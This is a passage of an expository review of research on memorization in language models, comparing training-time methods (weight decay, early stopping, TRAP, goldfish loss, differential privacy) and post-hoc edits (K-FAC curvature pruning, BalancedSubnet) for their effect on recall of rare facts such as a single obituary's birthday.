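In a larger test, the researchers took OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the standard method. The SAM version started with a slightly lower average benchmark score, 42.9 compared with 43.2. But its score fell 31% less than the standard version's after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, and 40% less when the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits. SAM showed no such benefit after fine-tuning on music.

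This is good evidence that flatness preserves general knowledge and skill. It is less informative about rare facts, such as the schoolteacher's birthday, because both measures are averages. The 4-bit training experiments in the previous section showed that a small change in loss can hide a much larger change in the recall of rare facts. If storing a rare fact usually takes a sharp adjustment, fine-tuning would damage such facts first, and SAM might either protect them or keep the model from learning them at all. To find out, researchers would have to test the model's recall of facts of known frequency before and after fine-tuning.

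### Weight decay

Weight decay makes every weight a little smaller at each training step. In AdamW, the optimizer behind many language models, the update has two parts. The first is the ordinary step, which turns the weights θₜ into θₜ′. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write the second part as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ′ − γₜλθₜ,

where γₜ is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. A value of 0.1 has become the usual default in pretraining.

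Under this formula, rare facts might fade because each step multiplies what earlier updates contributed to the weights by 1 − γλ. With a constant learning rate of γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, an update retains 74% of its size after 10,000 further steps. With λ = 1, it retains 5%. Later examples keep reinforcing common patterns, but they don't reinforce a fact from an obituary that appears once.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* includes the clearest test of this idea, using images. Each training example consisted of three small pictures, mostly handwritten digits, and the network had to predict the sum of their values. The researchers added ten characters from other alphabets, assigned them the values 0 to 9, and showed each one only once. These values were as arbitrary as birthdays, since nothing about a character reveals its value. Each test example contained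 two of the ten characters, which never appeared together in training.

| How the network combines the three pictures | Test loss, no decay | Test loss, decay of 0.5 | Training loss, no decay | Training loss, decay of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds three separate outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 | 0.0004 | 0.0245 |
| Linear layer on separate features | 0.17 | 1.55 | 0.0004 | 0.0505 |
| Two-layer network on separate features | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.0010 | 0.0264 |
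| Mixes the pictures from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 | 0.0023 | 0.0375 |

Without weight decay, the first three networks could add two values they had seen once each. With strong decay, their test loss was 5 to 16 times as high, though their training loss stayed close to zero. A developer watching the training loss could easily miss the damage. With 32,000 training examples, as in a related experiment by the same researchers, a loss of 25 on each of the ten examples that contained a rare character would add less than 0.01 to the average. The fourth network failed with or without decay, so storing rare items is useful for this task only if the network can also combine them.

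These were small networks, and the test compared only two strengths of decay. It also reused the same ten pictures, whereas a person asking about a birthday will seldom repeat the wording of the obituary. Garg and colleagues found a related effect in CIFAR-100, which contains some duplicate pictures with conflicting labels. Without decay, these duplicates were 36 of the 60 images with the highest curvature. With mild decay, only a few were among the highest-curvature images, and the researchers think this is because decay discourages memorizing them.

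For language models, the evidence is less direct. Han and colleagues pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters at different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on reasoning, commonsense and safety tasks. Models pretrained with more than the default decay usually learned the new tasks better, sometimes despite a worse pretraining loss. For instance, a billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter had a validation loss of 2.609 with a decay of 0.1 and 2.621 with 0.3, but the model with 0.3 did better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

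Han and colleagues also found that the gap between training and validation loss shrank steadily as decay increased. They treat this as a sign that the model has forgotten more of its training data, and they cite Bordt and colleagues, who found that decay made models forget individual benchmark questions they had seen. Strong decay also roughly halved the rank of some attention matrices, so they used fewer independent directions. That may help a model ignore noise, but it could leave less room for isolated facts.

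None of this measures the recall of rare facts. The gap in loss doesn't separate forgotten facts from forgotten wording.

The stage of training probably matters too. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used weight decay during fine-tuning, it barely changed how much private information the models memorized. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, also had little effect. Fine-tuning involves far fewer steps than pretraining, so weight decay has less time to erase anything.

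### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out data stops improving. It is based on the assumption that a model learns shared patterns before the peculiarities of individual examples. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on invented job applications, student essays that contained names and phone numbers, and medical cases with invented patient identifiers.

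For the last two, the researchers tested storage with closed-book prompts. For example, after training a model to extract an applicant's phone number from an application, they prompted it with only the applicant's name and application number. They compared the probability the model assigned to the right answer with the probability assigned by a reference model trained on the other half of the data. This comparison cancels out the effect of any pattern both models learned, so the remaining difference depends on the individual record.

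Memorization kept rising after validation loss reached its minimum, until training had lasted about ten times as long. Stopping training at the minimum therefore prevented much of it, but how much depended on what else was in the data. When the only thing to learn was applicants' contact details, the models had memorized very little by that point. In the essays, memorization rose from the start.

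An experiment with favourite numbers shows why. Most of the 2,000 training examples were ordinary job applications, and between 1% and 10% asked for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application. When the share was 1%, or 20 examples, the model memorized the numbers far more strongly than when it trained on those 20 examples alone. The 20 examples alone contained nothing general to learn, so training stopped after one pass. In the mixture, the other examples kept lowering the validation loss for several more passes, so training continued and the model had more chances to memorize the numbers.

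Whether early stopping keeps a model from memorizing a fact can depend on the text the fact appears in. A developer who fine-tuned a model on a list of birthdays would stop training almost immediately. If the same birthdays were scattered through obituaries, the model would have time to learn them while it was still improving at writing obituaries. That would harm privacy but help local historians.

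These models saw each record several times, so the results don't carry over directly to pretraining, which often makes a single pass through the data. If a model sees each obituary only once, stopping training sooner just reduces the number of obituaries it sees.

Studies of learning rates give another reason to doubt that flatter minima mean less memorization. Watts and colleagues found that higher peak learning rates in pretraining lowered the curvature in the direction of later fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that higher learning rates in fine-tuning increased memorization, even when they compared models with the same training loss. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different stages of training, but neither supports using a high learning rate to suppress memorization.

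### Penalizing what only some of the data supports

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a more selective penalty, called TRAP. They train a reference model on half of the data, then train the model they intend to release on the other half. For each token, the loss is

−log p + w × max(0, log p − log p_ref − ε),

where p and p_ref are the probabilities that the new model and the reference give to the right token, w is the strength of the penalty, and ε is a threshold, usually zero. With w = 1, a token stops contributing to learning as soon as the new model predicts it better than the reference does.

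If Holt's obituary is in the new model's half of the data, the reference model was not trained on her birthday and gives it a probability of 1/365. The new model therefore stops learning the date once it predicts it better than chance. If the obituary is in the other half, the new model is never trained on it. Either way, an ideal version of the method would remove the birthday. A fact that appears in two documents is more likely to be kept, because there is a 50% chance that the split puts one document in each half.

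With ordinary fine-tuning, the model memorized the 20 favourite numbers almost perfectly. TRAP reduced memorization nearly to the level of a model that had never seen them, and raised the overall loss by only a few thousandths of a nat. The researchers count this as a success because the numbers stand for secrets. The same result on obscure public facts would mean that the model had lost nearly all of them, with little change in the overall loss.

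### Turning memorization up

Instead of suppressing memorization, Zhang and Emami increase it on purpose and observe what else changes. Their Memory Dial mixes the standard loss with a second one:

L = (1 − α)L_std + αL_mem.

L_mem divides the model's scores by 0.1 before turning them into probabilities, which makes every difference between scores ten times as large. In a choice between two tokens, if the right one trails by 0.2, the standard loss is 0.80 and L_mem is 2.13. If it leads by 0.2, the losses are 0.60 and 0.13. L_mem therefore pushes the model hard until the right token is ahead. Training is normal at α = 0, so α can add pressure to memorize but can't reduce it below the usual level.

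For each of five multiple-choice benchmarks, Zhang and Emami added 50 questions with their answers to the training data, repeated them, and held back 950 others. Accuracy on the seen questions rose with α for all six models they tested. Raising α from its minimum to its maximum added about 10 percentage points for the smallest model and 21 for the largest, averaged over the benchmarks. Accuracy on unseen questions hardly changed, going from 43.6% to 43.1% in one typical case. However, the models' answers to open prompts became more repetitive.

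So memorization and generalization didn't compete in this range. But this doesn't mean a developer could reduce memorization below the normal level without harm. The unseen questions mostly test common knowledge and reasoning, so they don't measure whether a model benefits from having stored an obscure fact. Even perfect memory of 50 other questions wouldn't help a model answer them.

Zhang and Emami also gave a model the start of rare and frequent passages from their ordinary training text and measured its loss on the rest of each passage. Raising α from 0 to 0.8 lowered this loss from 32.4 to 27.2 for frequent passages and from 36.8 to 29.7 for rare ones. Rare passages improved more but were still harder to recall. Passages that occurred only once in the data also improved steadily, so the effect didn't depend on repetition. But a lower loss on a passage doesn't show that the model has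 learned the facts in it.

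## Deleting the weights that memorization uses

TRAP and weight decay act during training, but developers can also edit a finished model by removing the parts of its weights that it uses to recite. Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, found a way to identify these parts without a list of texts to forget. Their edit almost stopped a language model from reciting, but it also cut the model's accuracy on closed-book questions by 14% to 26%.

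Some people would accept that loss. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Goodfire's plain-language account of the work, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, suggested removing some of a model's knowledge and keeping its "cognitive core".

### Estimating curvature

The method edits matrices in a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately and have been linked to stored facts by earlier research. A matrix W multiplies a list of input numbers a, called activations, to produce the outputs Wa. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs, then the gradient for the weight connecting input j to output i is gᵢaⱼ.

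The Hessian of such a matrix is too large to compute. For a 4,000 by 11,000 matrix, it would have about 2 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues instead use K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training. K-FAC approximates the Fisher information matrix, F, whose entries are the average products of each pair of weight gradients. F equals the average Hessian if the target next token is sampled from the model's own predictions, so the method needs no labelled data.

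K-FAC treats the activations and the gradients as if they were independent:

E[gᵢaⱼ · gₖaₗ] ≈ E[gᵢgₖ] × E[aⱼaₗ].

The averages on the right are entries of two much smaller matrices, G for gradients and A for activations. In matrix form, F ≈ G ⊗ A. In the example above, G and A together have about 137 million entries. The researchers estimated both by running about 20 million tokens of training text through the model.

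### Why memorization is flat on average

An edit to suppress memorization removes the directions that are least sharp when averaged over many texts, even though a single memorized example tends to be sharp.

Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 texts, each of which depends on its own direction in the weights. Along that direction, the loss has a curvature of 100 for that text and zero for the other 999. A shared direction, used for grammar, has a curvature of 1 for every text. Averaged over all the texts, each memorized direction has a curvature of 100/1,000, or 0.1, while the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, ten times as high. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* that, in general, averaging over a dataset divides the curvature of a direction that only one example uses by about the number of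 examples.

Low average curvature is therefore a sign that few texts use a direction, whether the direction helps the model produce a licence agreement or a birthday. A sample of 20 million tokens probably wouldn't include Maren Holt's obituary. If her birthday depended on a direction that no other text used, that direction's estimated curvature would be the same as that of a direction the model never uses.

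Measurements inside OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, fit this account. At one layer, activations were 23% stronger for memorized passages than for other text along the flattest half of the directions, but 26% stronger for other text along the sharpest tenth.

### The edit

A and G each have a set of perpendicular directions called eigenvectors. The average squared activation along direction vⱼ is μⱼ, and the average squared gradient along direction uᵢ is λᵢ. A component of the matrix takes whatever arrives along vⱼ and sends it out along uᵢ, and its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ. The edit has four steps:

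1. Rewrite W as a sum of these components, W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. This changes nothing in the model.
2. Rank the components by λᵢμⱼ.
3. Keep components from the top of the ranking until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, such as 60%.
4. Set Cᵢⱼ to zero for all the others and convert the result back into an ordinary matrix.

For example, if the λ values are 4 and 1 and the μ values are 9 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The largest accounts for 72% of the total, so a threshold of 60% keeps one component and deletes three. The choice doesn't depend on the size of Cᵢⱼ, so the edit can delete a component that strongly affects a few texts.

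Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model, with a threshold of 60%. They chose these settings by testing several options on about 500 passages that the model had memorized, so the method still needed some labelled examples.

### What the model lost

The researchers tested the edit on another 500 or so passages from the training data and on 512 historical quotes that were not used to choose the settings. They had selected texts the model could recite, so it began at 99.9% on both sets. After the edit, it recited 3.4% of the training passages and 16.1% of the quotes exactly. The figures were 8.8% and 23.8% when counting every continuation that was at least three-quarters right.

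Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.04 to 22.84. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so this is an increase in loss of about 0.18. The damage varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Share of original score kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article: 76.0% to 72.0% |
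| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | PopQA: 80.7% to 59.8% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems: 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Historical quotes: 99.9% to 16.1% |

The clearest evidence that the edit removed access to stored facts rather than the ability to answer questions comes from TriviaQA. The edit lowered the model's score by 13 percentage points, from 78.0% to 64.8%, when the model had to answer without a relevant Wikipedia article, but by only 4 points when it was given one.

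Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests fell less. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test covering many subjects, the history score fell from 34.7% to 33.1% and the health score from 34.5% to 30.1%. Recognizing the right answer in a list may take less stored information than producing it. A developer who checked only this benchmark would probably underestimate how many facts the model had lost.

The drop in arithmetic accuracy is harder to explain, because addition follows rules. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorized many sums, or that precise calculation needs directions that few other tasks use. If the second explanation is right, some low-curvature directions would support specialized skills, and deleting them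 would damage those skills as well as remove memorized content.

### Which facts survived

The researchers compared 26 relations, such as a country's largest city, to see which facts were most fragile. Accuracy on the most frequent relations changed by only a few points, but accuracy on naming a company's chief executive, one of the least frequent, fell by 78% relative to the original model.

We would expect this pattern if rare facts use directions that few texts share, but the evidence is indirect. The ordering came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. It ranked relations by how readily that model had learned a simple linear structure for them, which only roughly tracks frequency. Relations also differ in ways other than frequency. For example, companies change their chief executives, so the training data may include several chief executives for the same company, whereas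 a country's largest city seldom changes.

The test also doesn't separate famous companies from obscure ones. If the trend continued down to facts that appear only once in the training data, Holt's birthday would be among the first lost.

Merullo and colleagues counted right answers but did not measure hallucination or abstention, so a lost fact could have become either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If the model never abstained, its rate of false answers on PopQA rose from 19% to 40%. The edit has no step that would teach a model to abstain, and the printed examples show fluent errors. Given the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the edited model placed Privet Drive in London, which the original sentence doesn't do. But a few examples can't establish a rate, and the researchers did not test whether the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy.

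### Wrong labels and true facts

The same method improved an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet after giving 10% of the images random labels. The model could fit those labels only by memorizing them. They then edited its first and last MLP layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
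|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled images given their wrong training label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Mislabeled images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

A model trained without wrong labels reached 77.2% on new images, so the edit recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to label errors.

The image model had memorized wrong labels. Once it lost the wrong label for a photograph of a tiger, it could classify the photograph using what it had learned from other tigers. But some of the items the language model had memorized were true facts, such as birthdays, which it could only guess after losing them. The higher accuracy on images therefore doesn't suggest that the edit would improve factual recall.

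The vision result also doesn't show how the edit affected the model's accuracy on unusual but correctly labeled photographs, which a model should memorize according to Feldman's theory. Overall accuracy could rise even if the edit made the model misclassify some of them, as long as removing memorized label errors helped more.

How well curvature separates shared directions from memorized ones also depends on where and how researchers measure it. Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher information exactly, one layer at a time, in a small image classifier whose training data included 500 images of random noise with random labels. In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions gave nearly full accuracy on real images and less than 30% on the noise. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as more directions were kept, so no threshold could separate them.

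In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the real images wrong labels. In one late layer, the edit separated correct from incorrect labels well when they estimated curvature from correctly labeled images only, but less well when they also included mislabeled images.

This suggests that a developer could protect facts by including the documents that contain them in the sample, though neither study tested this. One copy of an obituary would not be enough, because averaging would dilute its effect. The developer would have to give it extra weight, and so would need to know in advance that it mattered. Goodfire raises the possibility of applying the edit and then training useful memorized abilities back in, which would also require a list of what to restore.

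### Methods that start from known passages

Other methods begin with a list of passages that a model recites. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith et al., 2024) compares 17 ways to reduce memorization, including a new one, BalancedSubnet, which gave the best balance between forgetting and general performance. BalancedSubnet learns a mask that switches off individual weights. Training the mask raises the loss on the memorized passages while keeping it low on other text. In the Pythia 6.9B model, the method cut recitation from 89% to 7% and raised perplexity from 19.46 to 22.73.

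Merullo and colleagues applied BalancedSubnet to OLMo-2 7B for comparison, using the same 500 or so passages as the forget set:

| Measure | Original model | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotes recited | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
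| PopQA, closed-book | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |

BalancedSubnet kept far more facts at a similar perplexity, so reducing recitation does not always require a large loss of closed-book recall. But it left most of the quotes intact, because they were not in the forget set. It also damaged the model's writing. When prompted with memorized passages, the edited model often produced the word "measure" over and over. (The paper also gives BalancedSubnet a score of 0.268 on the 26 relations, compared with 74.9 for the original model. This could be a collapse or a figure on a different scale, so it is hard to interpret.)

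Developers must also decide what belongs in the forget set. Sakarvadia and colleagues note that in real text it can be hard to tell desirable memorization, such as facts and quotations, from undesirable memorization, such as personal information. They avoided this problem in their small test models by planting artificial errors in the training data. That makes the methods easy to compare but leaves out the true, rare facts that a developer would want to keep.

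Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, leave the weights alone and correct the model's activations as it writes. To calibrate the correction, they compare the model's probability for each token with that of a reference model less exposed to the same texts, much as TRAP does. The digits of a phone number stand out, because only the more exposed model can predict them. From such differences they calculate a detecting direction u and a correcting direction v. If h is the activation at some position and uᵀh exceeds a threshold in size, the system replaces h with

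h − β(uᵀh)v,

where β sets the strength of the correction. On Pythia 6.9B, this cut recitation from 89% to 7%, but perplexity rose from 19.46 to 29.15. In the same comparison, BalancedSubnet left 87% of the passages intact, compared with the 7% that Sakarvadia and colleagues report for the same model, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the settings.

A birthday would trigger this correction for the same reason that a phone number does. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a strong signal at a single token can reflect legitimate learning, and they tested a version that acts only after two strong signals in a row. For personal records that appeared three times in the fine-tuning data, the ordinary version cut exact reproduction from 77% to 1%. The two-signal version cut it to 35% but did less damage to the model's usefulness. It might leave a single-token fact intact, but a full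 date usually takes several tokens.

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. They chose 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads that the model could do without when predicting Wikipedia text. Recitation from 32-token openings fell by 91%, while perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Switching off the same number of heads at random raised perplexity to about 147. These results don't show whether the model kept rare facts, because perplexity mainly reflects frequent patterns and the study did not include closed-book questions.

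### How far memorization can be separated

The methods above assume that some parts of a model matter much more for recitation than for everything else. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue that recitation is too entangled with ordinary language ability for these methods to work well. They trained pairs of Pythia models from the same starting point on the same data, except that one model in each pair also saw a set of new passages repeatedly.

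The model that had never seen the passages could still predict about a quarter of the tokens that the other model had apparently memorized, from grammar and context alone. For the rest, the researchers copied internal activations from the exposed model into the unexposed one. When this made the unexposed model produce the next memorized token, the model could usually do so with its own weights in the layer under study, which had learned only from other text. Copying worked for one or two tokens at a time, never for a whole passage. Information about a passage was spread over many positions and layers.

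The Goodfire results are compatible with this. K-FAC finds directions that the model uses more for recitation than for most text, but not only for recitation, and deleting them also harmed arithmetic and factual recall. BalancedSubnet's better scores on closed-book questions show that the overlap between recitation and factual recall is partial, at least for common facts.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found a sharper separation. They divided memorized passages in Pythia models into those with more than five copies in the training data and those with five or fewer. For the frequent passages, updates from other training text tended to undo what the model had learned, so the passages needed repetition to survive. For the rare ones, other updates had almost no effect on average, because they moved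 the weights in unrelated directions. This would explain how a few rare passages survive the interference between common and rare material. (Rare passages that the model did not memorize were equally undisturbed, so the lack of interference isn't sufficient.)

The researchers then set to zero the tiny fraction of the model's weights that had contributed most to learning the memorized passages. The model almost stopped reciting these passages, while its loss on comparison texts rose by less than 0.1. But the test covered only 64 memorized passages per model, and Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on other predictions is unclear.

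A passage that a model no longer recites may also remain recoverable. Huang, Yang and Potts tested older unlearning methods by starting the prompt at a different point in the passage or replacing words with similar ones. On average, the altered prompts recovered 10 to 15 more tokens than the original prompt. For two of the three methods, the share of passages recovered in full rose from 22% to 56%. The K-FAC edit was more robust when Merullo and colleagues shifted the starting point, but the average recovered stretch still rose from about 7 tokens to 13.

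Merullo and colleagues expect some memorized text to return after further training, and they don't claim to have erased anything. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, recovered apparently forgotten passages by adding random noise to a model's weights. Such recovery is a privacy risk, because an attacker may find a prompt or a change to the weights that brings a secret back. The possibility of recovery doesn't help someone who asks the edited model for Holt's birthday in the ordinary way and gets the wrong date.

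## Token masking and privacy noise during training

Editing a trained model can leave memorized text recoverable, so some researchers try to prevent memorization during training. Goldfish loss excludes some of each passage's tokens from the training loss, which makes the model less likely to learn the exact wording. Differential privacy limits how much the model can depend on any single training example, including the facts in it. In theory, the model should still learn most rare facts under goldfish loss, while strict differential privacy should keep it from learning nearly all facts that appear only once.

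### How goldfish loss works

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, leave some of the tokens in every text out of the loss. The model still reads the whole text, but it never trains to predict the omitted tokens:

L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Gₜ is 0 if the loss omits token t and 1 otherwise, and |G| is the number of tokens the loss includes. The loss omits one token in k on average, and most of the experiments use k = 4.

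If the omitted tokens changed each time, a model that saw a passage often would eventually train on all of it. Hans and colleagues therefore choose them with a hash function, which turns an input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input. For each token, the procedure has three steps:

1. Take the h tokens before it, such as the previous 13.
2. Convert them into a number between 0 and 1.
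3. Omit the token from the loss if the number is below 1/k.

Copies of a news article on different websites then have the same tokens masked, even if the headers and advertisements differ. If h is too small, the model can also fail to learn useful phrases. With h = 7, for example, it might never learn the last word of "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

When the model reaches a token omitted from training, it has to guess, and a wrong guess usually takes it away from the original passage. Suppose a model gives every token of a memorized passage a probability of 99.9%. It will recite 256 tokens without a mistake 77% of the time. If it never trained on a third of the tokens and gives each of those a probability of 95%, the figure falls to 1%. For 16 tokens, the figures are 98% and 75%, so omitting tokens disrupts the recitation of long passages much more than short phrases.

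### Recitation and benchmark scores

To provoke memorization, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model trained with the standard loss reproduced 84 of the articles word for word, while the one trained with goldfish loss reproduced none.

They also trained models with 1.1 billion parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages that each appeared 50 times. With k = 3 or 4, the models' continuations were about as similar to the originals as those of a model that had never seen the passages. With k = 4, the continuations first diverged from the original at an omitted token in 81% of cases, which supports the explanation above.

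Benchmark scores did not differ systematically between the two losses. Goldfish loss makes training slower because it excludes a quarter of the tokens from the loss calculation. To match the standard model's loss on new text, the goldfish model had to be trained on 26.7 billion tokens instead of 20 billion.

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with models of up to 8 billion parameters, longer passages from Project Gutenberg books, and only one token in 50 omitted. They scored each continuation by the longest sequence of tokens it shared with the original in the same order, where 1 means a complete match and unrelated texts score about 0.18. After 128 exposures, the largest standard model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4.

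Their benchmark scores, in percent, were again close:

| Benchmark | 1B, standard | 1B, goldfish | 8B, standard | 8B, goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 68.1 | 67.7 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 33.4 | 32.1 | 42.2 | 43.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 40.4 | 40.4 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 21.8 | 19.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 23.7 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 27.0 |

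These results provide little evidence about rare facts. All the models scored close to chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where guessing would give 25% and 20%. The other three tests cover common knowledge, which appears in many documents.

Neither study isolated facts that appeared once. The passages that Hans and colleagues tested appeared 50 or 100 times. The Gutenberg experiment included 500 passages that appeared once, but the researchers tested only whether models recited them. Even the standard models recited no stretch of 50 tokens from passages seen fewer than eight times, so goldfish loss had no recitation to suppress there. Larger models may behave differently, since *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) reports that sufficiently large models can memorize training text in a single pass.

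### What goldfish loss does to a birthday

If Maren Holt's birthday is a single token and appears in one obituary, there is roughly a 25% chance with k = 4 that the model never trains to produce it. If the day, month and year are separate tokens, there is roughly a 58% chance that training omits at least one of them. With one token in 50 omitted, as in the Gutenberg experiment, these chances fall to about 2% and 6%.

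In Feldman's Zipf example, facts seen once account for about 8% of later queries. If each answer were a single token, losing a quarter of these facts would raise the error rate by about 2 percentage points.

A second obituary helps if its wording is different, because the hash then masks tokens separately in each one. The chance that the date is masked in both is about 6%. An exact copy doesn't help, because the hash masks the same token in it.

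A wrong guess at an omitted token is harmless in a novel, but it makes an obituary false if the token is part of a date. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, for example, the goldfish model harmlessly continued with a new sentence about horrible families that the press liked to write about.

Indirect evidence suggests that much of the content survives. After the 100 passes over Wikipedia articles, Hans and colleagues compared the meaning of each continuation with that of the original. The goldfish model scored 75%, compared with 97% for the standard model and 5% for a model that had not trained on the articles. They conclude that the goldfish model retains knowledge and could leak paraphrases. However, a continuation can score well on this measure and still give the wrong date.

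Goldfish loss does little to hide that a document was in the training data. In the experiment with 2,000 repeated passages, even with k = 4, a membership inference attack identified 88.5% of them as training data while wrongly flagging only one unseen passage in 1,000.

### Memorizing facts and memorizing text

Kirchenbauer and colleagues built the FictionalQA dataset to study how models learn facts and wording. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 events, write a fact sheet about each, and turn the fact sheets into documents in five styles, including news articles, encyclopedia entries and blog posts. They also generated questions about the documents, and their tests used only the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer without seeing the source.

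They then trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. Models trained on the fact sheets memorized them almost immediately but improved least on multiple-choice questions about the facts. Models trained on the varied documents improved more, and the improvement came well before the strongest models could recite all the documents. When fiction made up half or all of the training data, the models seemed only to memorize the text, without ever getting better at predicting new documents.

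Memorizing a text therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can use the facts in it, and a model can start to use facts before it can recite their source. But the comparison has two weaknesses. There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so the models saw each fact sheet more often. Accuracy also rose almost as much on questions about events the models had never trained on, so some of the improvement must have come from learning what the invented material was generally like.

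Recitation tests can also miss information that a model has stored. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues put each Gutenberg passage 4,000 tokens into a training text instead of at the start. Even after 128 exposures, their 8-billion-parameter model barely recited the passages. Yet its perplexity on them was 3.6, compared with 82 for passages it had seen once, so it had learned a lot about them.

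These findings are encouraging for goldfish loss, because a method can prevent recitation without necessarily removing facts, but less so for singleton facts, which by definition lack the varied wording that helped the models answer questions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using their dataset to study privacy-preserving training. To test goldfish loss on singletons, researchers would need to put each fact in one document, train on that document once, and compare recall when the hash omits the answer from the loss with recall when it doesn't.

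### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a randomized training procedure. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra example. A procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set Y of possible outcomes,

P(A(D) ∈ Y) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ Y) + δ.

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stricter privacy. If ε and δ are both zero, the example has no effect on the probability of any outcome. In practice δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the guarantee fails. The inequality also covers anything people later do with the model, so an outcome can be "the model gives the right date when someone asks for Holt's birthday".

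The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified version of stochastic gradient descent. Each training step has four parts:

1. Calculate a separate gradient for every example in a random batch.
2. Clip the gradients by shortening any that are longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Add them together, then add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate.
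4. Divide by the batch size and use the result to update the weights.

Clipping limits how much one example can change the model, and added noise obscures the remaining change. An accounting method calculates the privacy parameter ε from the noise level σ, the number of training steps, and the share of the data in each batch.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a billion-parameter Google model pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. Its settings show why such a model learns common patterns but not those found in only one sequence. Training took 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of σ = 0.614 and about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step. The dataset had 13 trillion tokens, so each sequence came up about four times and could move the model by at most about 4C in any direction, where C is the clipping norm. If all steps were equally large, the noise in that direction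 would add up to a standard deviation of 0.614 × √100,000 × C, or about 194C. A pattern found in one sequence in 1,000 came up about 52 million times, more than enough to stand out from the noise.

### The limit on a birthday

VaultGemma has a privacy budget of 2 and a δ of about one in 10 billion, and the guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose that Holt's birthday appears in only one sequence. Without that sequence, the model would have to guess, and averaged over all possible dates it would be right with a probability of 1/365. With the sequence,

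P(right) ≤ e² × 1/365 + δ ≈ 7.39/365 ≈ 2.0%.

Neither a different prompt nor a larger model trained with the same guarantee can raise this limit. It also keeps the birthday's memorization score below 2%, compared with 99.7% for a date the model has stored. If the 2,000 singletons in the birthday corpus had this protection, a model would get at most about 40 right on average, compared with five or six from guessing.

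The limit is 0.7% for a privacy budget of ε = 1 and 15% for ε = 4. Above ε = 5.9, the natural logarithm of 365, the formula does not limit accuracy.

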